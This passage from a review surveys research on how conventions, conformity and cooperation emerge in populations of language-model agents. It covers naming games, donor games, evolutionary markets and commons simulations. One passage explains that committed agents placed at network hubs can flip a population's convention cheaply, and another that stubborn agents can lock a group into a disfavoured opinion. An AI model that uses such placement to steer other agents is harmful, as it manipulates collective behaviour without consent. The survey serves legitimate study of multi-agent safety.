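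The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. At the end, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name in groups with minorities under 25%, compared with 72% to 100% in groups with minorities of 25% to 27%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues explain the sharp threshold with a simple model. Each person remembers about 12 past interactions and picks the name their partners used most often, since it would have earned the most. If everyone outside the committed minority still uses the old name, a person switches only if at least seven of their last 12 partners were committed. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,500 when the minority is 15% of the group and about 1 in 70 when it is 25%. Each convert then exposes others to the new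 name, so a modest increase in the minority can start a cascade. In the model, the critical mass is 24.3% in large groups, and lower if people have shorter memories.

The 25% figure comes from one setting, and Centola and colleagues say they do not expect it to be universal. Estimates from outside the laboratory vary far more. The 2024 review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* reports estimates from 3.5% to 40% across empirical and model-based work. Ashery and colleagues cite proposals of 30% to 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and evidence that minorities of 0.3% have set off changes in language and society. Observational studies cannot vary the size of a minority while holding everything else fixed, so some of this spread probably reflects differences in power, visibility or timing.

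The language-model results cover a similarly wide range, but the researchers controlled the incentives and the size of the minority, so much of the variation must come from the model and the established name the minority was trying to replace. The human and machine thresholds are still not directly comparable, because Centola and colleagues counted a success when more than half of the uncommitted people switched, a weaker criterion than near-universal agreement.

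### How time and position change the threshold

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) examines how time limits affect the measured critical mass, using simulations without language models. Ordinary agents copied whichever behaviour had been more common among their neighbours, while committed agents moved around the network. The measured threshold fell as the time limit rose from 200 steps to 5,000, and in many set-ups the committed minority always won eventually. Movement drives much of this effect, so the numbers do not carry over to the naming game, but a critical mass measured there in 30 population rounds may still be larger than the one needed over a longer period.

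For each of their eleven word pairs, Passaro and colleagues searched for the smallest share of committed agents that flipped a simulated population of 10,000 in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the median across word pairs, excluding cases in which the original consensus failed by itself.

| Model | Stronger word, free mixing | Stronger word, four neighbours each | Weaker word, free mixing | Weaker word, four neighbours each |
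|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

Under free mixing, the stronger word was harder to displace in 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. Giving each agent only four neighbours made both words easier to displace for GPT-4o and Phi-4, but made Llama's stronger word harder to displace. Sparse networks slow initial agreement, but they often leave the resulting convention easier to displace. A committed agent supplies a large part of what each of its four neighbours sees, and converted neighbours can then support one another.

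The position of the committed agents mattered more than the choice of network. Passaro and colleagues also tested networks in which most agents had a few links and a small number, called hubs, had dozens. The median critical mass was 2.6% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. In seven cases with committed agents in those positions, the convention changed only when the entire population was committed. An attacker who can choose well-connected positions therefore needs far fewer agents and does not have to tamper with any of the others.

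Committed agents can prevent agreement without winning converts. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), agents exchanged opinions, and making 10% of them stubborn barely moved the average opinion but reduced the share of runs reaching consensus from 100% to 0% for a Llama model and from 100% to 83% for Gemma-4B. That 10% is below most of the critical masses measured in the naming game, where minorities that are too small also leave populations divided, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

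A minority of agents that are free to change their minds can still hold out, depending on which opinion they start with. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), a 20% minority answering "Yes" disappeared in every run on all ten networks tested, while a minority of the same size answering "No" survived on several of them.

### Conformity against preference

Both majority influence and the agents' own leanings affect whether a consensus survives. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. Each agent in their experiment supports one of two opinions. At every step, the program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents' current opinions and asks which one it wants to support. The agent has no memory, does not see its own previous answer and gets no reward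 for agreeing.

Let *m* be the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if the group is evenly split. De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula fitted nearly all their data:

*P*(*m*) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]}.

*P*(*m*) is the probability that an agent picks A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The strength of conformity, β, sets how steeply the agent responds to the majority, and the bias, *h*, is positive if the agent leans towards A. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, for example, an agent picks A 69% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 4% of the time when everyone else supports B.

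To find out whether a group can stay on B despite leaning towards A, start with a balance condition. An agent's answer counts as 1 for A and −1 for B, so its average value is 2*P* − 1. The group stops changing, on average, when this equals the current *m*:

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

Suppose *m* moves slightly away from such a point. The average answer changes by β(1 − *m*²) times as much, because the slope of tanh is one minus its square. If that factor is below 1, which requires *m*² > 1 − 1/β, later answers shrink the disturbance and the state is locally stable. When β is 1 or less, a group cannot hold a majority against its own bias.

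The disfavoured state disappears when the factor reaches exactly 1, at *m* = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this value into the balance condition gives the largest bias that the state can survive:

*h*ₘₐₓ = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is 0.707 − 0.441 = 0.27. Some textbooks write the bias outside the bracket, as tanh(β*m* + *H*), in which case *H* = β*h* and the same limit is 0.53.

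With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, a group can stay on B, with about 94% of agents supporting B. If support for A rises above roughly 28%, the group tends to move to A. With *h* = 0.3, the group ends up on A wherever it starts.

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Gemini and GPT families on 100 opinion pairs. Most were political, but a few were harmless, such as cats versus dogs. The main experiments used groups of 50, and the researchers checked the formula for three models in groups of 20 to 500. A stable consensus against the group's bias was possible for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with GPT-5 mini. The researchers also ran simulations of 20 pairs per model, starting with a large majority on the disfavoured side, and the formula correctly distinguished the majorities that lasted from those that did not.

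In one example, Gemma 3 27B groups that started evenly split always moved to "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 70% of agents started on "biological sex classification", some runs ended on each opinion. When 90% did, nearly every run stayed with it. De Marzo and colleagues call this result "collective misalignment", but the term here means only that a group has settled against its own leaning, not that either opinion is better for people.

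The measurements also depend on the prompt's wording. The S-shaped curve persisted under five different introductions to the prompt, but β and *h* changed. For some pairs, a disfavoured consensus may be possible under one introduction but not another.

### After the committed agents leave

The same equation gives a critical mass if stubborn agents are added to the list that ordinary agents see. De Marzo and colleagues express this critical mass as the number of stubborn agents per ordinary agent, whereas the naming-game studies express it as a share of the whole population. The table gives both measures for a very large group with β = 2.

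| Ordinary agents' leaning | Stubborn agents per 100 ordinary agents | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the new opinion (0.2) | 4 | 4% |
| None | 19 | 16% |
| Towards the old opinion (0.2) | 40 | 28% |

A modest bias is enough to produce a sevenfold difference between attacking a weaker opinion and attacking a stronger one. The naming game shows a similar imbalance, although its agents see one partner at a time and remember past results.

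The equation also predicts that a group can keep a new opinion after the agents that caused the switch leave. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary Gemma agents to push them away from gender self-identification. The group switched and kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect, because the group's bias was too strong for the disfavoured opinion to persist without them.

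A group shows hysteresis when its state depends on its past as well as on current conditions. The researchers mapped this by gradually changing the number of stubborn agents from 30 on one side to 30 on the other, then reversing the process. The group switched at different points in each direction, but part of that gap could be delay. The researchers allowed 50 update steps before measuring at each new setting, and if each step updated one agent, as in their other simulations, the average agent had answered only once. The experiment in which the stubborn agents left altogether is more convincing evidence of hysteresis.

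*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar effect for factual claims. A claim spread only when permanent believers made up a substantial share of the population, but once everybody had adopted it, removing all the permanent believers changed nothing. The difference between the share needed to start a belief and the share needed to sustain it was largest for the least plausible claims. A bad convention may therefore persist after its source is removed.

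### Long-lived is different from permanent

A state is metastable if it withstands small disturbances but a rare, large one will eventually end it. For example, a marble in a shallow bowl on a shaking table rolls back after most jolts but will eventually jump out, and someone watching briefly would see no sign of this.

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, found a critical mass of about 10% for a two-opinion version of the classical naming game. Above that share, the time needed to convert everyone grows only with the logarithm of the population. Below it, the old opinion stays dominant for a time that grows exponentially with the population. It would last forever in an infinite population, but in any finite one a long enough run of chance meetings eventually converts everyone. A small group may therefore flip quickly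 even when the committed minority is below the critical mass.

Without committed agents, a consensus in the classical game is permanent, because no agent knows a second name. Baronchelli observes that most models treat consensus as permanent, although real attitudes, such as those toward unmarried couples living together, have changed within decades. Language-model agents usually keep a small chance of choosing the other option, so their consensus can break down without outside pressure.

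In the conformity model, group size strongly affects how long a disfavoured opinion lasts. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2 again, a group holding that opinion escapes only if support for the favoured one rises by chance from about 6% to 28%, against the pull of conformity. Multiplying the odds against each upward step gives an expected lifetime that grows roughly as e^(0.039*N*). Doubling the group from 50 to 100 agents makes the disfavoured opinion last about seven times as long. Going from 50 to 500 multiplies its lifetime by about 40 million.

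This calculation holds β and *h* fixed. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger groups tended to have a weaker bias and equal or stronger conformity, which would lengthen the lifetime further. A failure that is common among 50 agents could therefore almost never be seen among 500.

A state with no stability can also look permanent for a while. With *h* = 0.3, nothing holds the group on the disfavoured opinion, but its recovery is slowest when about 87% of agents still support that opinion. At that point, *m* rises by only 0.034 in the time each agent takes, on average, to answer once, so a brief run could easily show a nearly flat line. Repeating the run with larger groups helps to distinguish a metastable state from a slow recovery. If β and *h* stay about the same, a metastable state lasts far longer as the group grows, whereas a slow recovery takes about as long as before.

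## Selection experiments: cooperation across generations of agents

An agent usually loses nothing by following a convention, because everyone scores best by matching the others. Cooperation is harder to sustain, since each agent can score higher by accepting help and giving none. Several researchers have tested whether cooperation spreads when a program repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring agents and adds newcomers that learn from the rest.

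### Indirect reciprocity and the donor game

In indirect reciprocity, people help strangers because a reputation for helping makes others more likely to help them later. The donor game isolates this motive. In each round, the program pairs agents at random and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can give up *c* units to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*, or do nothing. Everyone gains in the long run if all donors give, but any single donor keeps the *c* units by refusing.

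In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out when giving is rational if agents alternate between donor and recipient every round and never meet the same partner twice. Suppose donors help only recipients who have never refused anyone. A donor who gives loses *c* now and receives *b* in the next round, so giving is worthwhile if γ*b* ≥ *c*, where γ is the weight an agent puts on a payoff one round away. This reasoning fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to give in that round, which removes the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the start. Even in an endless game, universal refusal is also an equilibrium, so we can't predict from theory alone whether a population will cooperate.

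The simplest kind of reputation is an image score, which rises when a donor gives and falls when it refuses. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, explain why it is not enough to sustain cooperation. Helping only recipients with a high score keeps out free riders if *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance of knowing the recipient's score. But once free riders are gone, agents that help everyone do as well as the selective ones. If the indiscriminate helpers take over, free riders can return.

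Under more robust norms, a donor in good standing keeps that standing after refusing a recipient in bad standing, which is called justified punishment. When reputations are either good or bad, eight norms can keep cooperation stable, and all of them include justified punishment. To apply one of these norms, a donor has to know whom the recipient refused, not just that it refused.

### Ten generations of advice

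Vallinder and Hughes put 12 agents in each population, all running on the same model. Every agent starts with 10 units of a resource. A donor can give up any share of what it holds, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The game lasts 12 rounds, but the agents don't know this. The researchers prompt each agent to maximise its own final holdings and tell it that the best-performing half will survive.

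Before the first round, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy, which the harness repeats whenever the agent has to donate. The donor also sees a short trace of the recipient's reputation: the share the recipient donated in the previous round, the share the recipient's partner had donated in the round before that, and one further step back. This is just enough for the donor to judge whether a low donation was a justified punishment.

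After the game, the six agents with the most resources survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, with the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy." The 12 agents then play the game again, and the process continues for ten generations in all. Whoever receives in the final round has an advantage, so the researchers run each generation's game twice and average the scores, with each agent receiving last in one of the two games. They run the full experiment five times for each model.

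Vallinder and Hughes pair agents to prevent direct reciprocity, and they write that no agent ever faces a previous partner. That can't be true over 12 rounds, because each agent has only 11 possible partners, or six if roles strictly alternate. The repeat pairings probably matter little, since the prompt doesn't list a donor's own past encounters.

Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. GPT-4o populations became less cooperative in all five runs. Results for Gemini 1.5 Flash varied a lot, and in several runs cooperation rose for a while and then collapsed. All three models date from 2024, so this ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

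The researchers measured cooperation by average final resources, which exaggerates differences in generosity because donations compound. If every donor gives 50% of its holdings, the average agent ends with about 390 units, compared with about 930 at 60% and 30,720 at 100%. A steep rise in resources can therefore reflect a modest change in behaviour. In the best run of each model, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

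The written strategies also changed. One first-generation Claude agent planned to start with 40% and then donate the average of the three donations in the trace, kept between 10% and 70%. A tenth-generation agent started with 62%, weighted the three donations unequally, added 19 percentage points and cut its donation to anyone who had given less than 24%. It also planned to give more in the last 14% of rounds, although it could not know when those were. The opening donation in a GPT-4o strategy fell from 20% in the first generation to 6% in the tenth. Strategies grew more complicated in all three models, so complexity alone is not a sign that a cooperative norm has developed.

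### Starting conditions, punishment and reputation

Cooperation failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs. First-generation agents had donated 44% and 47% on average in those two runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs some minimum level of initial cooperation to avoid sliding into mutual defection. The results fit this explanation, but even if first-generation donations had no effect, the two failed runs would have the lowest donations by chance one time in ten.

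With a threshold, cooperation would have two stable outcomes, as some naming-game conventions do. But here the 12 agents write their own opening strategies, so chance differences in a few sentences could lead two populations of the same model to different outcomes.

In another version of the game, donors could also punish recipients by spending *x* units to take 2*x* away from them. Claude populations ended up with more resources than in the version without punishment, and more of their runs improved. Gemini populations ended up with much less, and GPT-4o changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%.

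Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters, or about four times in the 7,200 encounters across five runs, if both games in each generation count. Punishment itself is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement. The threat may have been enough, because the prompt warned agents that others might punish them. The improvement could also be luck, since each condition had only five runs and the results differed widely between runs.

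The reputation trace seems to have mattered more. When the researchers cut it from three donations to one, cooperation rose less among Claude agents and the small rise among Gemini agents disappeared. This is a partial maintenance test, because it removes some of the information that agents need to reward and punish one another. But Vallinder and Hughes point out that the longer trace may help in a simpler way, by giving agents more evidence of how much others typically donate. Changing the multiplier on donations from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not alter each model's overall pattern.

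### Selection or biased copying?

Cooperation can increase across generations because generous agents earn more and survive more often, which would show that the group rewards cooperation. It can also increase even if the group doesn't reward cooperation, because newcomers may write more generous strategies than the ones they read, whichever agents survive.

The Price equation, named after George Price, separates the two. In Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it takes the form

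Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Here *z* is a trait of each parent, such as the share it donates, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the average from one generation to the next. A parent's fitness, *w*, is its share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, so the average fitness is always 1. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. E is the average over all parents, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when parents with high values of the trait tend to have high fitness.

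The derivation starts with the new average, E[*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)], which weights each parent's offspring by the parent's fitness. Subtracting the old average, E(*z*), leaves E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Because E(*w*) = 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of *w* and *z*. Gardner calls this covariance the selection term and E(*w*Δ*z*) the transmission term.

Suppose 12 agents donate 50% on average. The six survivors average 45%, so the six that the program removes must average 55%. Six newcomers read the survivors' advice and write strategies that average 57%. The new mean is (45 + 57)/2 = 51%, so cooperation has risen.

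To apply the equation, we count each survivor as the parent of itself and one newcomer, so each survivor has a fitness of 2 and each removed agent has a fitness of 0.

- Selection: E(*wz*) − E(*z*) = 45 − 50 = −5 percentage points.
- Transmission: newcomers exceed their parents by 12 points and make up half the new generation, which adds 6 points.

Selection favoured the less generous agents, but newcomers rewrote the advice in ways that raised generosity by more than selection lowered it. Average cooperation therefore rose, and someone looking only at the averages would think it was evolving through selection.

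Vallinder and Hughes consider this explanation. In the best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. There is also some evidence of selection, which favoured the more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run and two of the GPT-4o run, but they describe the effect as quite weak. They acknowledge that their design can't rule out a bias in how newcomers write strategies. To test for it, they would need to compare new strategies against a fixed background population.

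A fixed background matters because a donation depends on the other agents as well as the donor. An agent that matches whatever its recipient gave last time will donate more among generous agents, even if its strategy stays the same. In the Price equation, that increase goes into the transmission term, along with the effect of rewriting strategies. Parentage is also harder to assign than in biology. Each newcomer reads six strategies with their scores, and if it mostly copies the top scorer, that agent is arguably its real parent and should be assigned a higher fitness.

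Chance also complicates the results, because with only 12 agents, survival depends partly on who meets whom. Generous agents may do well in one generation just because they were lucky. Gardner describes removing the effect of chance by using expected fitness, which is averaged over everything that could have happened. An experimenter can approximate this average only by repeating the run many times.

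Gardner also stresses that the equation is an identity and yields no predictions without a model of how fitness and copying work. The equation is still useful here because researchers who see cooperation rise tend to assume selection caused it. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that even among people, apparently well-designed traditions may owe more to biases in transmission than to selection. Language models rewrite almost everything they pass on, so the concern applies to them at least as strongly.

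### A market with a neutral control

The obvious remedy is to rerun the experiment with survivors chosen at random. The selection term then averages zero, so any steady change must come from copying. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) includes such a control, citing its absence from Vallinder and Hughes's design.

Each population has 20 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each round, all the agents get the same arithmetic problem, which requires multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting the results. The agents differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the problem. They start with 1,000 units of currency and earn 100 for submitting any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each output token costs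 1.

An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt. The program replaces it by having the same model rewrite the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents "with variation". The neutral condition has no money. Each round, the program removes two agents at random and rewrites the prompts of randomly chosen agents. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

The agents have no access to the market's rules, get no feedback and have no memory. The model that rewrites the prompts has no access to the rules either. In the donor game, by contrast, newcomers see the game's objective and how well each strategy scored, so they can improve on the advice by reasoning about it.

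| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |

The accuracy market's result would be misleading without the neutral control. Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where nothing favoured accurate agents. The neutral rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and ten runs are too few to settle whether it is real. Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't exclude a bias towards more elaborate prompts. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market than in the neutral condition, so selection did affect accuracy. The researchers could not attribute the market's rise in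 token use to selection.

The control probably overstates how much rewriting contributed in the accuracy market. The neutral condition replaced two agents per round, compared with an average of 0.74 in the accuracy market, so any bias in rewriting had many more chances to accumulate.

The token market gives the clearest evidence of selection, because the population moved in the opposite direction from the control. Accuracy collapsed even though only tokens had a price. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more answered more accurately (correlation 0.82), so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Prompts from the final rounds included "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The process had not finished, since an average agent still spent 160 units a round to earn 100.

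These agents never communicate or trade, and one agent's answer doesn't affect another's payoff, so what evolved was a trait rather than a social norm. But the study shows that selection can act on language-model agents within 25 rounds without any of them reasoning about it, and that the direction of change can't be inferred from the averages without a control. Adding a donor game with randomly chosen survivors would be simple and cheap. In 2024, one run of the original cost $10.21 with Claude and nine cents with Gemini.

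### Tournaments with exact copies

Another way to isolate selection is to copy agents unchanged. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) did this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The main tournaments started with two copies each of 12 types of player. Two types were language models, from Google and OpenAI, and ten were classic programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, all the players played each other, and types that scored above average gained copies for the next phase.

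The result depended on how long matches were likely to last. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and grew from 2 agents to 16 of the 24. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and had died out by the third phase. When the chance was 10%, both models cooperated in more than 85% of their moves, and GPT-4o mini grew from 2 agents to 3 while Gemini stayed at 2. Cooperative agents were therefore at a disadvantage only when matches were likely to end before their partners could reciprocate. The researchers ran each condition once, so the exact counts mean little, but the difference at 75% is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

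*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a different approach, in which a model writes complete strategies in advance and then turns them into code. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the test with four newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies on request. Twelve agents, each with one of these three attitudes, then played matches of 1,000 rounds, using strategies drawn from the set for their attitude. At each step the program copied an agent, favouring those with high payoffs, and replaced another agent with the copy, until all 12 had the same attitude.

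This design provides a neutral baseline without an extra experiment. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would take over with probability proportional to its initial share. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 500 runs, using strategies from the most direct of three prompts. "Noise" means each move had a 10% chance of being flipped.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
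|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Without noise, selection worked strongly against aggression, even when aggressive agents started with eight of the 12 places. Cooperative strategies earn nearly the maximum when they meet one another, and over 1,000 rounds they can retaliate against a defector. Noise removed much of this advantage, presumably because an accidental defection sets off retaliation between players who would otherwise cooperate. When the models had written their strategies for a disguised version of the game, such as a trade negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash populations with noise and an aggressive majority became fully aggressive in 77% of runs. This was above the baseline,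 so selection favoured aggression under those conditions.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes that GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of his four models, whereas OpenAI's model came last in the donor game. These results do not show that OpenAI's models became more cooperative, because the two games differ and his models wrote cooperative and aggressive strategies at the prompt's request. His test measures which of these strategies win and provides little evidence about what an agent would choose without such instructions.

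### Large groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperation fared much worse in large anonymous groups, where direct punishment is much harder than between two players who meet repeatedly. The study simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either collective or selfish. The models had written their strategies beforehand. In each generation, the agents played in groups, knowing only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Each user then compared results with a random other user and sometimes copied that user's choice of model and attitude.

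By design, occasional random changes were equally likely to make a selfish user collective or a collective user selfish, so without selection about half the users would be collective. After 2,000 generations in groups of 64, only 9% to 19% of users were collective, depending on which of three games they played. Total payoffs were 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of four, 18% to 56% of users were collective, and payoffs were 57% to 91% on the same scale.

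Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to group selection. When groups are small, some consist entirely of collective agents by chance, and these groups do so well that others copy their members. If half the users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four is entirely collective, whereas a group of 64 practically never is. Group size also changes the payoffs in one of the games, a public goods game. A player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so a player in the larger group gains nearly twice as much by holding back.

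The number of generations depends on how readily users copy each other, so it does not predict how long such a decline would take. A user copied someone with an equal payoff half the time, and even the largest possible advantage raised that only to 73%. Willis and colleagues present the results as showing where competition leads and make no claim about its speed. They also left out reputation, communication and any way to punish free riders, which other experiments with shared resources include.

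### Newer models and the donor game

Later research suggests that newer models would not simply reproduce the 2024 results. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas and found that all of them consistently defected when they played a game only once. It then added arrangements that can make cooperation advantageous, including repeated play, visible reputations, binding contracts and a mediator to which players can delegate their choice. Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation through repeated play deteriorated sharply when partners changed.

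Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by letting models with above-average payoffs take up a growing share of the population. With these arrangements in place, selection made cooperation more frequent. Selection on payoffs favours whichever agents earn more under the rules, so it can promote cooperation, although in an ordinary one-off dilemma it favours defectors.

Zhu and colleagues tested the donor game on eight models, most of them from 2025, but without generations or selection. When agents could see only their own encounters, six of the models never gave anything, while GPT-4o mini gave 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. When each recipient could publish a comment about its donor and the game had no fixed end, cooperation rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on the model. When agents knew the game was finite, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length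 before they answer, mostly refused to give even with these comments, though some ordinary chat models kept giving.

Zhu and colleagues criticise Vallinder and Hughes for using a finite game, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. The criticism is only partly fair, because players can reason backwards from the last round only if they know which round it is, and Vallinder and Hughes withheld that. Still, the criticism suggests that a small change in the prompt could decide whether a population of reasoning models cooperates at all.

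*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) reports that most model families are also moving from image scoring towards a reputation norm abbreviated SS. In research on indirect reciprocity, SS usually stands for "simple standing", under which donors lose their good reputation only by refusing to help someone in good standing. That norm allows justified punishment, so newer agents might protect cooperation better than the 2024 populations did, if cooperation gets started.

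Starting cooperation may be the harder part. Gardner shows that the selection term equals the variance of a trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against that trait. If every agent in the first generation gives nothing, the variance is zero, so selection cannot increase giving, however well the survivors would have rewarded a generous agent. The first donations would have to come from newcomers who depart from the advice they read.

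## Shared-resource games: what keeps cooperation going

A donor who refuses to give hurts one recipient, but an agent that takes too much from a shared resource leaves everyone, including itself, with less later. Economists call this a commons problem, and fishing is a standard example.

### A lake that regrows

Suppose five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills, so they can fish indefinitely. If each catches 12 tons, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and in the third month the agents try to catch 60 tons when only 40 are left. Each ends up with about 32 tons in total, compared with 120 over a year of catching 10 tons a month.

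The effect of slight overfishing grows each month, because fish that are caught don't breed. If four agents keep to 10 tons a month and one takes 12, the lake starts the first five months with 100, 96, 88, 72 and 40 tons of fish, and runs out during the fifth.

A greedy agent can still gain more than the others if they catch less to compensate. When one takes 20 tons and the other four cut back to 7.5 each, the lake refills and the greedy agent has more than twice as much as any other. Restraint is also pointless for an agent that expects the others to empty the lake. Cooperation here depends on what agents expect of one another, as in Bicchieri's account of social norms.

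### GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim around this lake. Each month, five agents running on the same model privately choose their catches. The program carries out all the choices at once and publishes them, and the agents then talk freely. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other scenarios, sheep on a shared pasture and factories polluting a river, use the same arithmetic. A run counts as a survival if the resource lasts 12 months.

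Each model had 15 runs, five per scenario. GPT-4o survived eight of them, Claude 3 Opus seven, GPT-4 Turbo six, Qwen-110B three and GPT-4 one. The other eight models in the main results never survived, and several, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used up the whole resource in the first month of every run. All of these models are now old, so the ranking doesn't describe current ones.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of a catch. When models chose a catch on their own, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Scores on this test explained 92% of the variation in survival time between models.

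The researchers then added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the largest catch everyone could take without shrinking the stock. Groups survived four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues call this "universalization", after the moral question of what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gives agents the answer to a calculation many had been getting wrong, so the improvement is weak evidence that moral reasoning helped.

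Talking also helped agents conserve the resource. Among the four models that survived most often, groups that could not talk overused it by 22% more. A classifier labelled 54% of what the agents wrote as negotiation, 45% as sharing information, and only 1% as a category that covered both punishing others and excusing one's own behaviour. The agents agreed on limits but hardly ever rebuked anyone, so their restraint looks more like a negotiated plan than a norm that the group enforces.

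Piatti and colleagues tested whether such a plan could withstand a violator. They let four GPT-4o agents play for three months, then added a selfish newcomer that had not seen the earlier discussions. Groups survived in five of 15 runs instead of eight, a difference that could easily be chance. Their catches also became much less equal. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and cut back after the others discussed it.

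### How newer models do

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a version of the GovSim fishery with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Rehm added starvation, so each agent needs seven tons a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. Five agents therefore need 35 tons a round, while a full lake can supply 50.

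In the basic version, agents could talk but could not make binding rules. The fishery lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent still active in 29 of 40 runs, and nobody starved in 21 of those. That is a clear improvement on 2024, when most models never survived. The comparison is rough, because the fishery was the easiest of the three original scenarios and an agent that starves stops fishing. Still, more than a quarter of the groups failed to last, even though the lake could feed them comfortably.

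### Social learning and voted norms

GovSim's prompt explains how the resource regrows, and a model's training data may include similar games. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives agents no payoff formula, so they must infer the consequences of fishing from what happens to them and to others.

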